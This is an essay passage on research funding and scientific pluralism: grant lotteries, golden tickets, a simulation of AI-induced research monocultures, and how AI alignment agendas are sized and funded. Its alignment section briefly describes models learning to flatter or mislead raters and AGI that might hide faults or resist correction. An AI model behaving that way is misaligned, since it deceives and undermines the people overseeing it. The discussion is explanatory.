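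That last argument assumes that some readers care about the question. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that the stain Palmer later used was unsuitable for detecting them. Palmer cited their paper. Researchers working on stomach bacteria would have had good reason to point out the problem with the stain in 1954, but hardly anyone had followed up Freedberg and Barron's work. So the corrected history weakens Zollman's claim about communication but gives some support to Feyerabend, who thought that the faults of an accepted view may stay hidden when nobody is developing an alternative.

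The bacterial hypothesis still seems to have been abandoned too early. Šešelja and Straßer argue that it was worth pursuing in the 1950s even after Palmer's study, because its supporters had promising lines of work and could have answered each of the main objections. Researchers had ruled out two particular bacteria, which did not fairly test the idea that some bacterium was responsible. Repeating Palmer's study with a silver stain would have needed a few hundred biopsies and no new technology. In the calculation from the section on Lakatos, funding a small group would have cost very little, while the delay meant some thirty years of operations and recurring ulcers. But nobody in 1954 could have known how worthwhile the research would be, and doctors had just watched several other theories about infection fail.

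### When everyone asks the same adviser

Researchers who never speak to each other may still end up doing the same thing if they all take advice from the same source. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned in 2024 that widespread use of AI tools could produce scientific monocultures in this way. Researchers might have an "illusion of exploratory breadth", believing they were considering every possibility when they were considering only those that suited the tools.

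*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) tests this idea in a simulation. It represents a research strategy as a list of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain animal model in developing a drug. As in Alexander and colleagues' more complicated landscapes, the value of each decision depends on some of the others (nine in the main results). An AI tool can advise on ten of the decisions but not on the other ten, which might include how to recruit patients for a trial.

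A community has 100 researchers, each with the expertise to explore some of the decisions alone. In every round, a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of looking at colleagues' strategies and copying the most successful one if it is better than their own. Otherwise, the researcher either changes one decision and keeps the change if it helps, or asks the AI tool. The first tool that Fazelpour and colleagues tried gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the ten relevant decisions of whoever is currently doing best. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of the same community without AI.

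To measure diversity, they took the average number of decisions on which two researchers differed and added this up over the whole run. The tool that gave uniform advice reduced diversity in every setting, by 25 per cent on average.

This was not always bad. When the ten decisions the tool could advise on depended little on the other ten, moderate use of AI helped the community find better strategies. When the two halves depended more on each other, the tool gave almost no benefit, and heavy use made the final results worse. The best researcher's choices often did not suit people who had chosen differently on the other decisions, and asking for advice used up rounds they could have spent exploring.

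The tool raised performance early on, whatever the researchers' own abilities. When each researcher could explore only five decisions alone, a small benefit remained at the end. When each could explore fifteen, the early gain often turned into a loss, because everyone had settled on a fairly good strategy before anyone had found a very good one. A funder who judged such a tool by its first results would therefore tend to overrate it, especially in a field with broadly skilled people.

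Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two ways of making the advice more varied. In the first, the tool picks at random from the top tenth of researchers instead of always copying the best. This helped when the two halves of the problem were nearly separate, but otherwise people just received a wider range of unsuitable advice. In the second, the tool looks at a researcher's whole strategy and recommends the one change that would improve it most. This helped with a much wider range of problems. When people used the tool sparingly, diversity was also about as high as it was without AI, or slightly higher. The gains were larger when researchers focused their own exploration on the decisions the tool could not help with.

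The personalised tool is highly idealised, because it knows everything about each researcher's work and exactly what every change would achieve. Nothing in the simulation is a real AI system, and the uniform tool does no more than copy the current leader. The results therefore apply about as well to a standard textbook or an influential reviewer who recommends the same methods to everyone. (A later section considers AI systems that do alignment research themselves.)

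The simulation probably understates the danger of bad advice. The simulated researchers can see at once whether a suggestion would improve their strategy, so the worst a poor suggestion can do is waste a round. Real scientists often ask for advice because they can't judge the answer themselves, and they may not discover a mistake for years. The doctors who accepted Palmer's result could not tell from his paper that he had missed bacteria that were there.

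## Grant lotteries and other ways to fund unpopular research

Funders usually ask specialists which applications to support, and most specialists in a field work on its leading approach. Haber and Einstein rejected Polanyi's theory in good faith, and a referee can reject a grant application in the same way. Several funders now limit the power of referees, either by drawing lots or by letting one person overrule the rest. These schemes are worth having only if dominant groups keep others out, and there is some evidence that they do.

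### What happens when a leading scientist dies

If an eminent scientist's presence keeps newcomers out of a subject, newcomers should enter it after the scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research.

To define each scientist's subject, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers the scientist's laboratory had published in the last five years of his or her life and used software from the medical database PubMed to find other papers on the same topic by any author. This gave them 3,076 narrow subfields. They compared changes in the number of papers in these subfields with changes in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

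After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Within five years the rise had made up for the fall. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on other literature, and they published about 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent.

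The dead scientists had apparently not blocked anyone directly. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on a grant panel of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. The scientists' allies may have mattered more. In subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist, outsiders' output rose by about 14 per cent if few of the scientist's collaborators sat on NIH panels, but did not measurably rise if more of them did. Other differences between the subfields could explain this correlation.

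The newcomers did not necessarily have better ideas, since citations measure attention. They also left other subjects to work on this one, so science as a whole may not have gained. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers had overturned what people in the subfield believed. The fall in the co-authors' output may be a loss if some of them gave up lines of work that nobody else continued. A small programme built around one person could end when that person dies.

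### How reviewers score unusual proposals

Reviewers might also keep out new approaches without meaning to. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

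Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. A librarian had assigned the keywords from a standard medical list. After adjusting for topic and the applicant's record, they found that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among fairly conventional proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

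Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. But the researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores those projects received were accurate.

Evaluators also scored proposals closer to their own expertise about a point lower, which counts against the view that referees mainly promote their own kind of work. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more faults. A small programme may therefore gain less than its members hope from having its own specialists as referees, though this experiment compared people from different subjects, not members of rival schools.

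Some unpopular research programmes are old. A chemist who applied for a grant to work on phlogiston today would use combinations of ideas that have been in print for two centuries. A funder could therefore remove all bias against novelty and still never support a programme that the field had considered and rejected.

### How a partial lottery works

In the simplest partial lottery, reviewers reject applications that fall below a minimum standard, and the funder draws lots among the rest until the money runs out. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, adopted the method in 2022 for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000. Its Fellows decide which applications pass, and about 60 per cent do.

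Other funders rely less on chance. In its Experiment! scheme, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation let a jury choose some projects and drew others by lot from the same pool of eligible proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation ranks applications and draws lots only when it cannot separate those near the funding line. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a reanalysis of Swiss scores that found the ranking near that line too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off.

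A lottery can fund a small research programme even when reviewers rank its proposals low. Suppose a funder has 20 grants and receives 100 proposals, 10 of them from the small programme. Reviewers pass 60 proposals, including six from the small programme. If the funder draws the 20 winners at random from those 60, each proposal has a one-in-three chance, and the small programme will receive two grants on average. If the funder instead chose the 20 highest-ranked proposals, and reviewers had ranked those six near the bottom, the programme would receive none.

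A draw does not correct bias in the reviewers' initial screening. If reviewers had passed only two of the small programme's proposals, the programme could expect less than one grant on average. A draw also cannot fund an approach that nobody applies to work on. In 1954 hardly anyone was studying stomach bacteria, so a lottery for ulcer research would probably have paid for more work on acid.

On average, a lottery awards grants to each approach in proportion to its share of the acceptable proposals. This protects a small programme from the majority's ranking, but leaves it small.

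### What the evaluations have found

A study involving Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre followed 88 applicants for New Zealand's Explorer Grants for an average of 3.8 years. The Health Research Council had drawn the winners at random from a shortlist, so the losers made a fair comparison group. Winners published 5 per cent fewer papers than losers and received 6 per cent more citations. Because the sample was so small, the true effect on papers could have been anything from a third fewer to 39 per cent more.

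The New Zealand study measured what difference the money made to people on the shortlist, not whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel. The Volkswagen Foundation's scheme comes closer to testing that because it used both a jury and a lottery. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, the scheme brought in more women and early-career researchers, and the jury's projects and the lottery's did not differ in standard measures such as the number of publications or patent applications. Perhaps the jury could not tell which eligible proposals were best, or perhaps these measures are too crude to show that it could.

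The British Academy's published figures are mostly about applicants and award holders. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round. The share of researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent among applicants and from 11 to 17 per cent among award holders. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, used the Academy's fellowship schemes, which did not switch to a lottery, as a comparison and put the increase at about 500 applicants a year.

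The gap between Asian researchers' share of applications and their share of awards was two percentage points before and after the lottery began, so the lottery seems to have worked mainly by attracting different applicants. That may be valuable, but it doesn't show whether the Academy now supports a wider range of approaches, because people of different backgrounds may use the same methods. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too few to judge the research.

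The evaluation with the most information about the research itself covers 1000 Ideas, a scheme for risky projects that the Austrian Science Fund has run since 2019. Grants are between €50,000 and €175,000 for up to two years. The Fund's board screens anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which ones deserve funding, and the Fund uses a draw in the final selection. The consultancy Technopolis evaluated the scheme for the Fund, and its final report is Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*.

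Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* summarises the results. Success in the draw was less closely linked to an applicant's past citations than in the Fund's ordinary grants, and work that crossed disciplines or combined ideas in unusual ways had a better chance. Citations to the resulting papers also varied more from project to project. About a quarter of award holders said they had not achieved their original aims, though many had learned something useful.

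This is what one would hope for from a scheme for risky research, but the draw can't be responsible for all of it. A draw can help novel proposals only by stopping reviewers from ranking them down. The scheme also hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and tells people in advance that their projects may fail, and any of these could have changed who applied and what they proposed. Technopolis recommends keeping the scheme separate from ordinary grants, because a "protected space" for failure is hard to create inside them.

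### Why chance might do better than judgement

Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, has made the most detailed argument for random funding. In "Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration" (2019), he added a central funder to Weisberg and Muldoon's simulated landscape, where height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn. In his version, scientists need a grant to work on a project, and the landscape changes as they work because repeating a discovery is worth little.

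In Avin's model, research is a landscape of possible projects, and peer reviewers can judge only those close to existing work. If the funder always picks the best projects it can see, scientists stay near the promising areas they already know and exhaust them. Random choice sends some scientists into unexplored areas. Avin found that funding methods with a random element did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes. On small ones, random choice adds little because reviewers can already see most of the projects.

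Funding some projects at random can make sense even when reviewers are fair and careful. Suppose the best projects that reviewers can recognise are worth 3 units each. Among the projects they cannot judge, one in 20 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing. A project picked at random from this second group is worth 5 units on average, so the funder should sometimes pick one. If only one in 50 is worth 100 units, the average is 2 and the reviewers' choice is better. The case for random funding therefore depends on the success rate of projects that reviewers cannot judge, and that rate is very hard to find out.

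An actual lottery is also less likely to fund unfamiliar research than the one in Avin's model. It draws from submitted proposals, after reviewers have removed those they find implausible, and most of the rest may follow the leading approach. A funder who wanted more unfamiliar research would have to set a low threshold for plausibility and attract unusual applicants, as the Austrian Science Fund tries to do.

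Wang describes a study that tested whether review panels' rankings of 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute could distinguish those that led to a highly cited paper from those that did not. The rankings scored 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an Australian study, 59 per cent of the funded grants would sometimes have missed out if the funder had chosen different reviewers.

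The American result understates how much panels know, because it includes only applications good enough to be funded. Someone who looked only at professional basketball players might likewise conclude that height hardly matters. Wang avoided this problem by looking up how often people later cited 10,625 submissions that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The rejected papers with the highest average reviewer scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection would have.

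Reviewers' scores thus contain some information even about work they reject. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related objection that the two-step lottery can fund a weaker proposal over a clearly better one. The Swiss method largely avoids this by drawing lots only among proposals too close to separate. But it does not help an unpopular programme whose proposals never get near the funding line, so a lottery that relies more on reviewers' judgement gives less protection to work they misjudge.

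### Paying for people

Some funders choose a researcher and let that person choose the project. "Incentives and Creativity" (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared investigators supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on NIH grants. Howard Hughes investigators have about five years before their first review, can change direction freely and usually get a second chance if early work fails. The NIH pays for a defined project over a shorter period and is less forgiving when the scientist applies for renewal.

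After their appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published nearly twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 per cent as expected from the comparison group. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. Changes in their keywords suggest that they also took up new lines of work. Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional research.

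The Howard Hughes Medical Institute did not choose its investigators at random, however, and it may have spotted promise that their earlier records did not show. It also gave them a good deal of money, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of patience from that of a larger budget.

Long grants to people seem to be a good way to create new approaches. They protect an old approach only as long as the recipients want to work on it, because they are free to change direction. They also tend to go to people who have already impressed the field. When Haber's institute doubted Polanyi's theory of adsorption, he might have won such a grant for his work on fibres and chemical reactions, and could then have spent some of it on adsorption. Someone known only for an unpopular theory would have had much less chance.

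### One enthusiastic reviewer

Another method, called a golden ticket, lets each reviewer fund one proposal even if the rest of the panel objects. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used it since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The idea is that averaging a panel's scores favours proposals nobody objects to over those that one reviewer loves. Such votes could change some funding decisions. In one set of Swiss applications, 53 of the 239 that failed had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line.

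Wang used the rejected conference papers to test whether a lone supporter knows something the others don't. For each paper, he took the gap between the highest and second-highest scores and adjusted it for the panel's average. He then considered what would have happened if the conference had accepted a tenth more papers each year. Papers chosen for having one unusually keen reviewer did no better than papers chosen by lottery, and ended up 7.75 percentile points below those with the best average scores.

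One possible explanation is that a lone high score is often a mistake. If four reviewers each judge a paper's quality with some random error, scores of 8, 4, 4 and 4 are weaker evidence of quality than four scores of 6, and the reviewer who gave the 8 is probably the one who erred.

But none of the reviewers in Wang's data had a golden ticket. A reviewer who has only one may use it carefully, for reasons not reflected in the scores. Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare, very large success. He could find no citation record for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers. Citations are an especially poor measure for a minority programme, because a paper that would interest only 15 people can't collect many citations, however good it is.

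A golden ticket can start a new approach or keep an old one going only if a reviewer already believes in it, so the choice of panel matters more than the rule. If a funder appoints one reviewer from each active programme, each programme is guaranteed a grant. If all the reviewers come from the leading programme, their tickets will mostly support its more eccentric members.

### What Feyerabend might have funded

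Taken literally, Feyerabend's principle of proliferation would require funders to support every alternative and never withdraw funding. In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (2018), the philosopher Jamie Shaw argues that Feyerabend still provides the basis for a sensible way of organising research if his principle is combined with an idea from Charles Sanders Peirce.

Peirce treated the choice of which theory to work on partly as a question of economics. Scientists have limited money, time and energy, so a hypothesis that is cheap to test may deserve to go first even if it is probably false. Suppose one test costs £1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success, while another costs £50,000 and has a 2 per cent chance. A funder could instead spend the £1 million on 20 different tests of the second kind. If their outcomes are independent, at least one will succeed about a third of the time.

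In his thesis, *A Pluralism Worth Having*, Shaw uses such considerations to limit both proliferation and tenacity. This gives funders a reason to reject a proposal without having to show that its theory is wrong, which Feyerabend did not provide. It also suggests a more modest job for reviewers, who may be poor at predicting which theory will succeed but can usually estimate what a test would cost and whether its result would be informative.

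Under Peirce's rule, somebody should have repeated Palmer's ulcer study with a better stain, since that would have been cheap. The rule gives less support to a programme that needs expensive equipment or years of training before it can test anything. Kinetic theorists cost little to employ, but they needed decades to reach a decisive test of the second law.

Shaw contrasts his proposal with Kitcher's "well-ordered science", in which research priorities should match those that well-informed citizens would agree on after careful discussion. He thinks Feyerabend's approach is more promising. Kitcher's has the advantage of giving the public a say in which questions matter, but citizens would have to rely on experts to tell them which approaches might answer those questions, and the experts' agreement may be what a pluralist wants to guard against.

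### Reserving a share

None of the methods described so far guarantees that a particular programme will survive. In the example with 20 grants, each acceptable proposal has a one-in-three chance of funding. If grants last two years, a group that must win every draw for ten years has a 1 in 243 chance of doing so. Few people would train for a career with those odds. The small programme as a whole does better because it enters six proposals in each round. It has a 92 per cent chance of winning at least one grant in any given round, but about a one-in-three chance of winning nothing in at least one of the five rounds.

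A funder can remove the risk that a small research programme wins nothing in a grant lottery. It can hold the draw as usual and, if none of the programme's six proposals wins, give one of them the last of the 20 grants. On average, this takes less than a tenth of a grant per round from other applicants. The guarantee costs so little because the programme has several acceptable proposals in the draw and usually wins a grant anyway. If reviewers never passed a programme's proposals, the funder would have to set money aside and find other people to judge them.

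Even this guarantee keeps a programme going only in name. The grant may go to a different laboratory each time, so that nobody stays long enough to pass on a difficult technique. And if an approach needs 15 people and a shared instrument, ten separate grants of £10,000 will not pay for either. One large award to a group for perhaps ten years would solve both problems, but the funder would lose much more if it chose badly.

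Reserving a share of funding for an old approach is the most direct way to protect it, but also has the most obvious drawbacks. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate programme, and researchers will have a reason to exaggerate their differences to qualify. A group that does not have to compete may also stop trying. The funder can limit this risk by requiring a minimum standard and fixing the date of the next review. It can also ask for a list of predictions and how they turned out, as Lakatos wanted.

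If reviewers' scores are as informative about grants as they are about the conference papers Wang studied, each grant that a funder reserves or draws by lot will on average go to a slightly weaker project than the one it would otherwise have funded, at least as measured by citations. With reserved grants, the funder at least knows which programme it is supporting.

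## How AI alignment research is divided and who funds the small agendas

AI alignment is a young field with many rival research programmes, which its researchers call agendas. Most concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. A company first trains such a model on vast amounts of text, then trains it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This second stage can go wrong, because a model rewarded for pleasing the people who rate its answers may learn to flatter or mislead them. Many researchers worry more about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, because it might hide its faults and resist correction.

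Nobody has built AGI, so researchers disagree about which problems it will bring and how to study them in advance. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory that first ran in 2026, call the field "pre-paradigmatic". They think funders and employers favour work that is easy to explain and assess. They argue that people in an unsettled field can produce such work quickly only by accepting some framework too early and doing normal science inside it.

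### Where the researchers are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field into about 70 agendas and gives rough estimates of how many people work on each. It covers the year to 30 November 2025. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one.

Arb Research calls the largest agenda by far "iterative alignment". Engineers train a model, look at how it behaves, and train it again to behave better. The table compares this agenda with some smaller ones.

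| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Full-time equivalents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improve the behaviour of current models by repeated training | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which computations a model's parts perform | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that an AI system's outputs meet a safety specification | 10–100 |
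| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method would work with enough data and computing power | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict rare behaviour from a model's structure | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | Find out when a system that modifies itself will stay safe | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Learn from the brain circuits behind human social instincts | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI | 3 |

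AI companies pay for most iterative alignment, and they would need much of it anyway to make products that customers can use. A charity or government could not move the 500 people doing this research to other work. It controls only its own, much smaller budget, and it has little reason to spend that on work that companies already fund.

According to Arb Research, people who rely on iterative alignment tend to assume that problems will appear gradually and that a model can't easily deceive people without practice. If so, engineers can correct each fault as it appears. Tiling agents, heuristic explanations and brain-like AGI safety are all meant for a world where such assumptions fail. Reverse engineering is too, and at least 100 people work on it. The field therefore does study the harder cases, but few people work on the more theoretical approaches.

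The estimates are very rough. Arb Research's staff spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the agendas, and used only public information. They tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but say they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems". A theorist who worked through 2025 without publishing could easily be missing. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, paid for the review.

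The contrast between large and small agendas also depends on where Arb Research drew the boundaries. It treats iterative alignment as one agenda, although the people doing it have no common leader and may not think of themselves as a group. It splits theory much more finely. Eight of its theoretical agendas total between 14 and 73 full-time equivalents, and some people may be counted in more than one. Even the higher figure is about a seventh of the 500 for iterative alignment, so the imbalance is real, but it is smaller than 500 to 3.

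### Three small agendas

Researchers on tiling agents study AI systems that can modify themselves or build their own successors. A system that designs a more capable successor cannot predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would hardly be more capable. It has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as what it knows about the successor's goals. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, describes tiling as his main research programme. He hopes to find conditions under which such trust would be reasonable, and thinks they would also help people decide when to trust AI.

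Heuristic explanations are meant to help estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up reliably in testing. A model might do something disastrous only when two conditions arise inside it at once. If each condition occurs in one input out of 3,000, independently of the other, the disaster occurs about once in nine million inputs. A company that tested a million inputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Someone who understood the mechanism could measure how often each condition occurs, which takes far fewer tests, and multiply the two rates.

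A real model is much too complicated for anyone to find all such mechanisms by hand. A small group, mostly at the Alignment Research Center in California, is looking for ways to find them automatically. They currently aim to predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as testing it on samples would, and to prove that their predictions are that accurate.

Brain-like AGI safety is a research agenda based on the guess that AGI will use a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that nobody has invented yet but that resembles how people learn. Human social and moral instincts come partly from particular circuits in the brain. If researchers understood how these circuits make people care about one another, they might be able to build something similar into AI. The agenda would probably be much less useful if AGI turned out to be a larger version of today's language models.

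These agendas cost very little. The third needs at most a handful of salaries and no large computers. But none is likely to produce a decisive test soon, so a funder cannot justify supporting them by Peirce's rule, which favours hypotheses that are cheap to *test*.

### How agent foundations lost its home

Until 2024 Demski worked on the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. Agent foundations is the attempt to define precisely what an agent is, what it means for one to have goals, and how it should reason and decide. Tiling is one of the problems in this area.

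In January 2024, MIRI (2024) explained that it had changed its strategy. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it now put more hope in persuading governments to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy as its new top priority, but said it would still support some technical research.

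Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the organisation. As AI improved, both became more pessimistic about whether this kind of research would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or letting it become an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI still as its legal sponsor. They decided it was better to part, and praised the team's work.

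A shortage of money does not seem to have forced the decision. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and said it had not needed to raise more for some time. Its leaders thought the team's ideas would come too late, but did not claim they were wrong. In the earlier calculation about when to close a programme, that view is a low estimate of p, the yearly chance that something happens to make the programme worth expanding.

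One reader of the announcement asked why MIRI would drop this research while campaigning for a halt to AI development, since a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The reader had a good point, because the team would have had more time if MIRI's campaign was more successful.

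Demski wrote that the discussions leading up to the closure, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of 2024. More than a month after losing his post he had no new funding, so he invited readers to support him through Patreon, a website for regular donations. Someone pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then on offer to earn an annual salary.

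The agenda nevertheless survived. Arb Research lists new papers and essays from 2025 by Demski and by Scott Garrabrant, another member of the team. It also quotes Demski as writing that he and his usual colleagues, after years of drifting apart, had begun to reach a shared view. Other groups took on related work. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported that its American sister project had hired two researchers for the learning-theoretic agenda while MIRI was moving away from mathematical research.

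Some people thought the team would do better on its own. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed his mind after talking to the team's members. He concluded that an organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money and choose its own direction, rather than depend on people who had stopped believing in the work. At the time, though, the team had not agreed on a leader or a common plan. Independent researchers can keep publishing without either, but they can seldom offer jobs to newcomers, and an agenda needs newcomers to outlast its founders.

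It is too early to say whether MIRI was right. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser the following year (MIRI, 2025), one employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Soares and Yudkowsky could agree with that judgement of past research and still expect too little from the next ten years.

### Refine: training people to start new agendas

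Unlike the agent foundations team, which had an agenda but lost its employer, some projects have tried to create new agendas. The most direct attempt was Refine, which Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Most training programmes placed newcomers with an established researcher, whose agenda they usually adopted. Shimi wanted people who would develop radically different agendas of their own.

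Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argues that people outside the field were held back by the belief that they needed advanced mathematics and philosophy, or a background in machine learning, when a good deal of useful work required less. It adds that those who started anyway got almost no feedback, because they had to ask other researchers for it and did not know any.

Refine offered a three-month fellowship with travel, housing and about $3,000 a month after tax. Five people took part, so the stipends came to about $45,000, not counting other costs. Shimi chose applicants for resourcefulness and unusual ways of thinking. They were to spend the first month studying the alignment problem and existing approaches to it. In the other two, they would invent and test new ideas, discard most of them, and try to finish with one worth another six months of work. Conjecture had no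 claim on what they did afterwards.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after Refine ended, Shimi scores the programme nought out of five because none of its five participants had a radically new agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first. The group had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme.

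Shimi blames the recruitment first. He advertised on websites and in discussion groups whose members already followed AI safety, so the applicants had much in common, and linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. Grant lotteries have the same weakness. He also thinks he should have selected more strictly for people who were ready to start at once and could cope with working alone. He would have spent more time teaching participants to find flaws in existing theories.

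Shimi also came to doubt the aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to whoever comes next. He thought that might be sensible for someone with no ideas, but he had his own research to do. Other training programmes had also grown in the meantime, so he planned no second group.

The test was very small, with only five people over three months, and Shimi set a very high standard, since few scientists have founded a research programme in a summer. The result is stronger evidence that the timetable was too short than that the idea was wrong. It would have been useful to know what the five were doing several years later.

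AFFINE's first seminar, in 2026, was a larger attempt at something similar, with thirty participants and mentors including Demski. The organisers first told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It worked better to tell them directly that the goal was ambitious theory, on which they could not make much progress in a month. A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. The organisers admit that they cannot measure whether people thought without worrying about output, which was what they most wanted. Refine had already shown that satisfied participants do not necessarily start new agendas. AFFINE plans a fellowship for longer work, which would remove one of Refine's main limits.

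### The Alignment Project: recruiting other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to attract unfamiliar ideas by paying established researchers in other fields to apply what they already know, rather than by training newcomers to alignment. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund of that name began in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment team.

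The fund's money comes from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. At the same exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, around six times what MIRI expected to spend in 2024. OpenAI says its money did not affect how the fund chose projects, but allowed it to support more of those that had already passed expert review.

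OpenAI gives a pluralist reason for contributing. Its own researchers concentrate on methods that need its most advanced models and a lot of computing power. It thinks outsiders should do some theoretical and "uncorrelated" work, in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI improves. This is the right kind of insurance, because a second approach adds little if it depends on the same assumptions as the first. OpenAI made this argument even though it has invested heavily in the dominant methods.

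The fund seeks variety mainly across disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by academic field, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and invites proposals on problems it does not list. OpenAI mentions projects in computational complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute), economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

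This almost certainly brought in people whom Refine's advertisements would never have reached, but it is less clear how many new agendas they brought. The institute's own team works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question too hard to answer unaided. Complexity theorists can help work out when an honest debater would win. A grant for that work would bring a new discipline into alignment but add people to an agenda the institute already favours. To find out how far the fund widened the field, someone would have to sort its projects by their assumptions about AI rather than by the researchers' departments.

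The fund's future is also uncertain. In March 2026 the fund still told applicants on its website to expect a new round that summer. By August it said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. An economist with a two-year grant can go back to economics when it ends. That makes it easier to persuade people to try alignment, but also means that a new line of work could disappear as soon as the first grants run out.

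### Coefficient Giving: a funder's list of topics

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a much larger funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In February 2025 it published a request for proposals in technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over the following five months. Applicants first sent a statement of about 300 words, and staff invited the promising ones to write a full proposal.

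The short first stage made it easy for outsiders to apply, but the request also listed 21 research areas, so applicants knew in advance what the staff thought worthwhile. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models or attempts to understand their internal workings. Arb Research classifies the accompanying list of research directions as red-teaming, which means attacking models to expose their faults.

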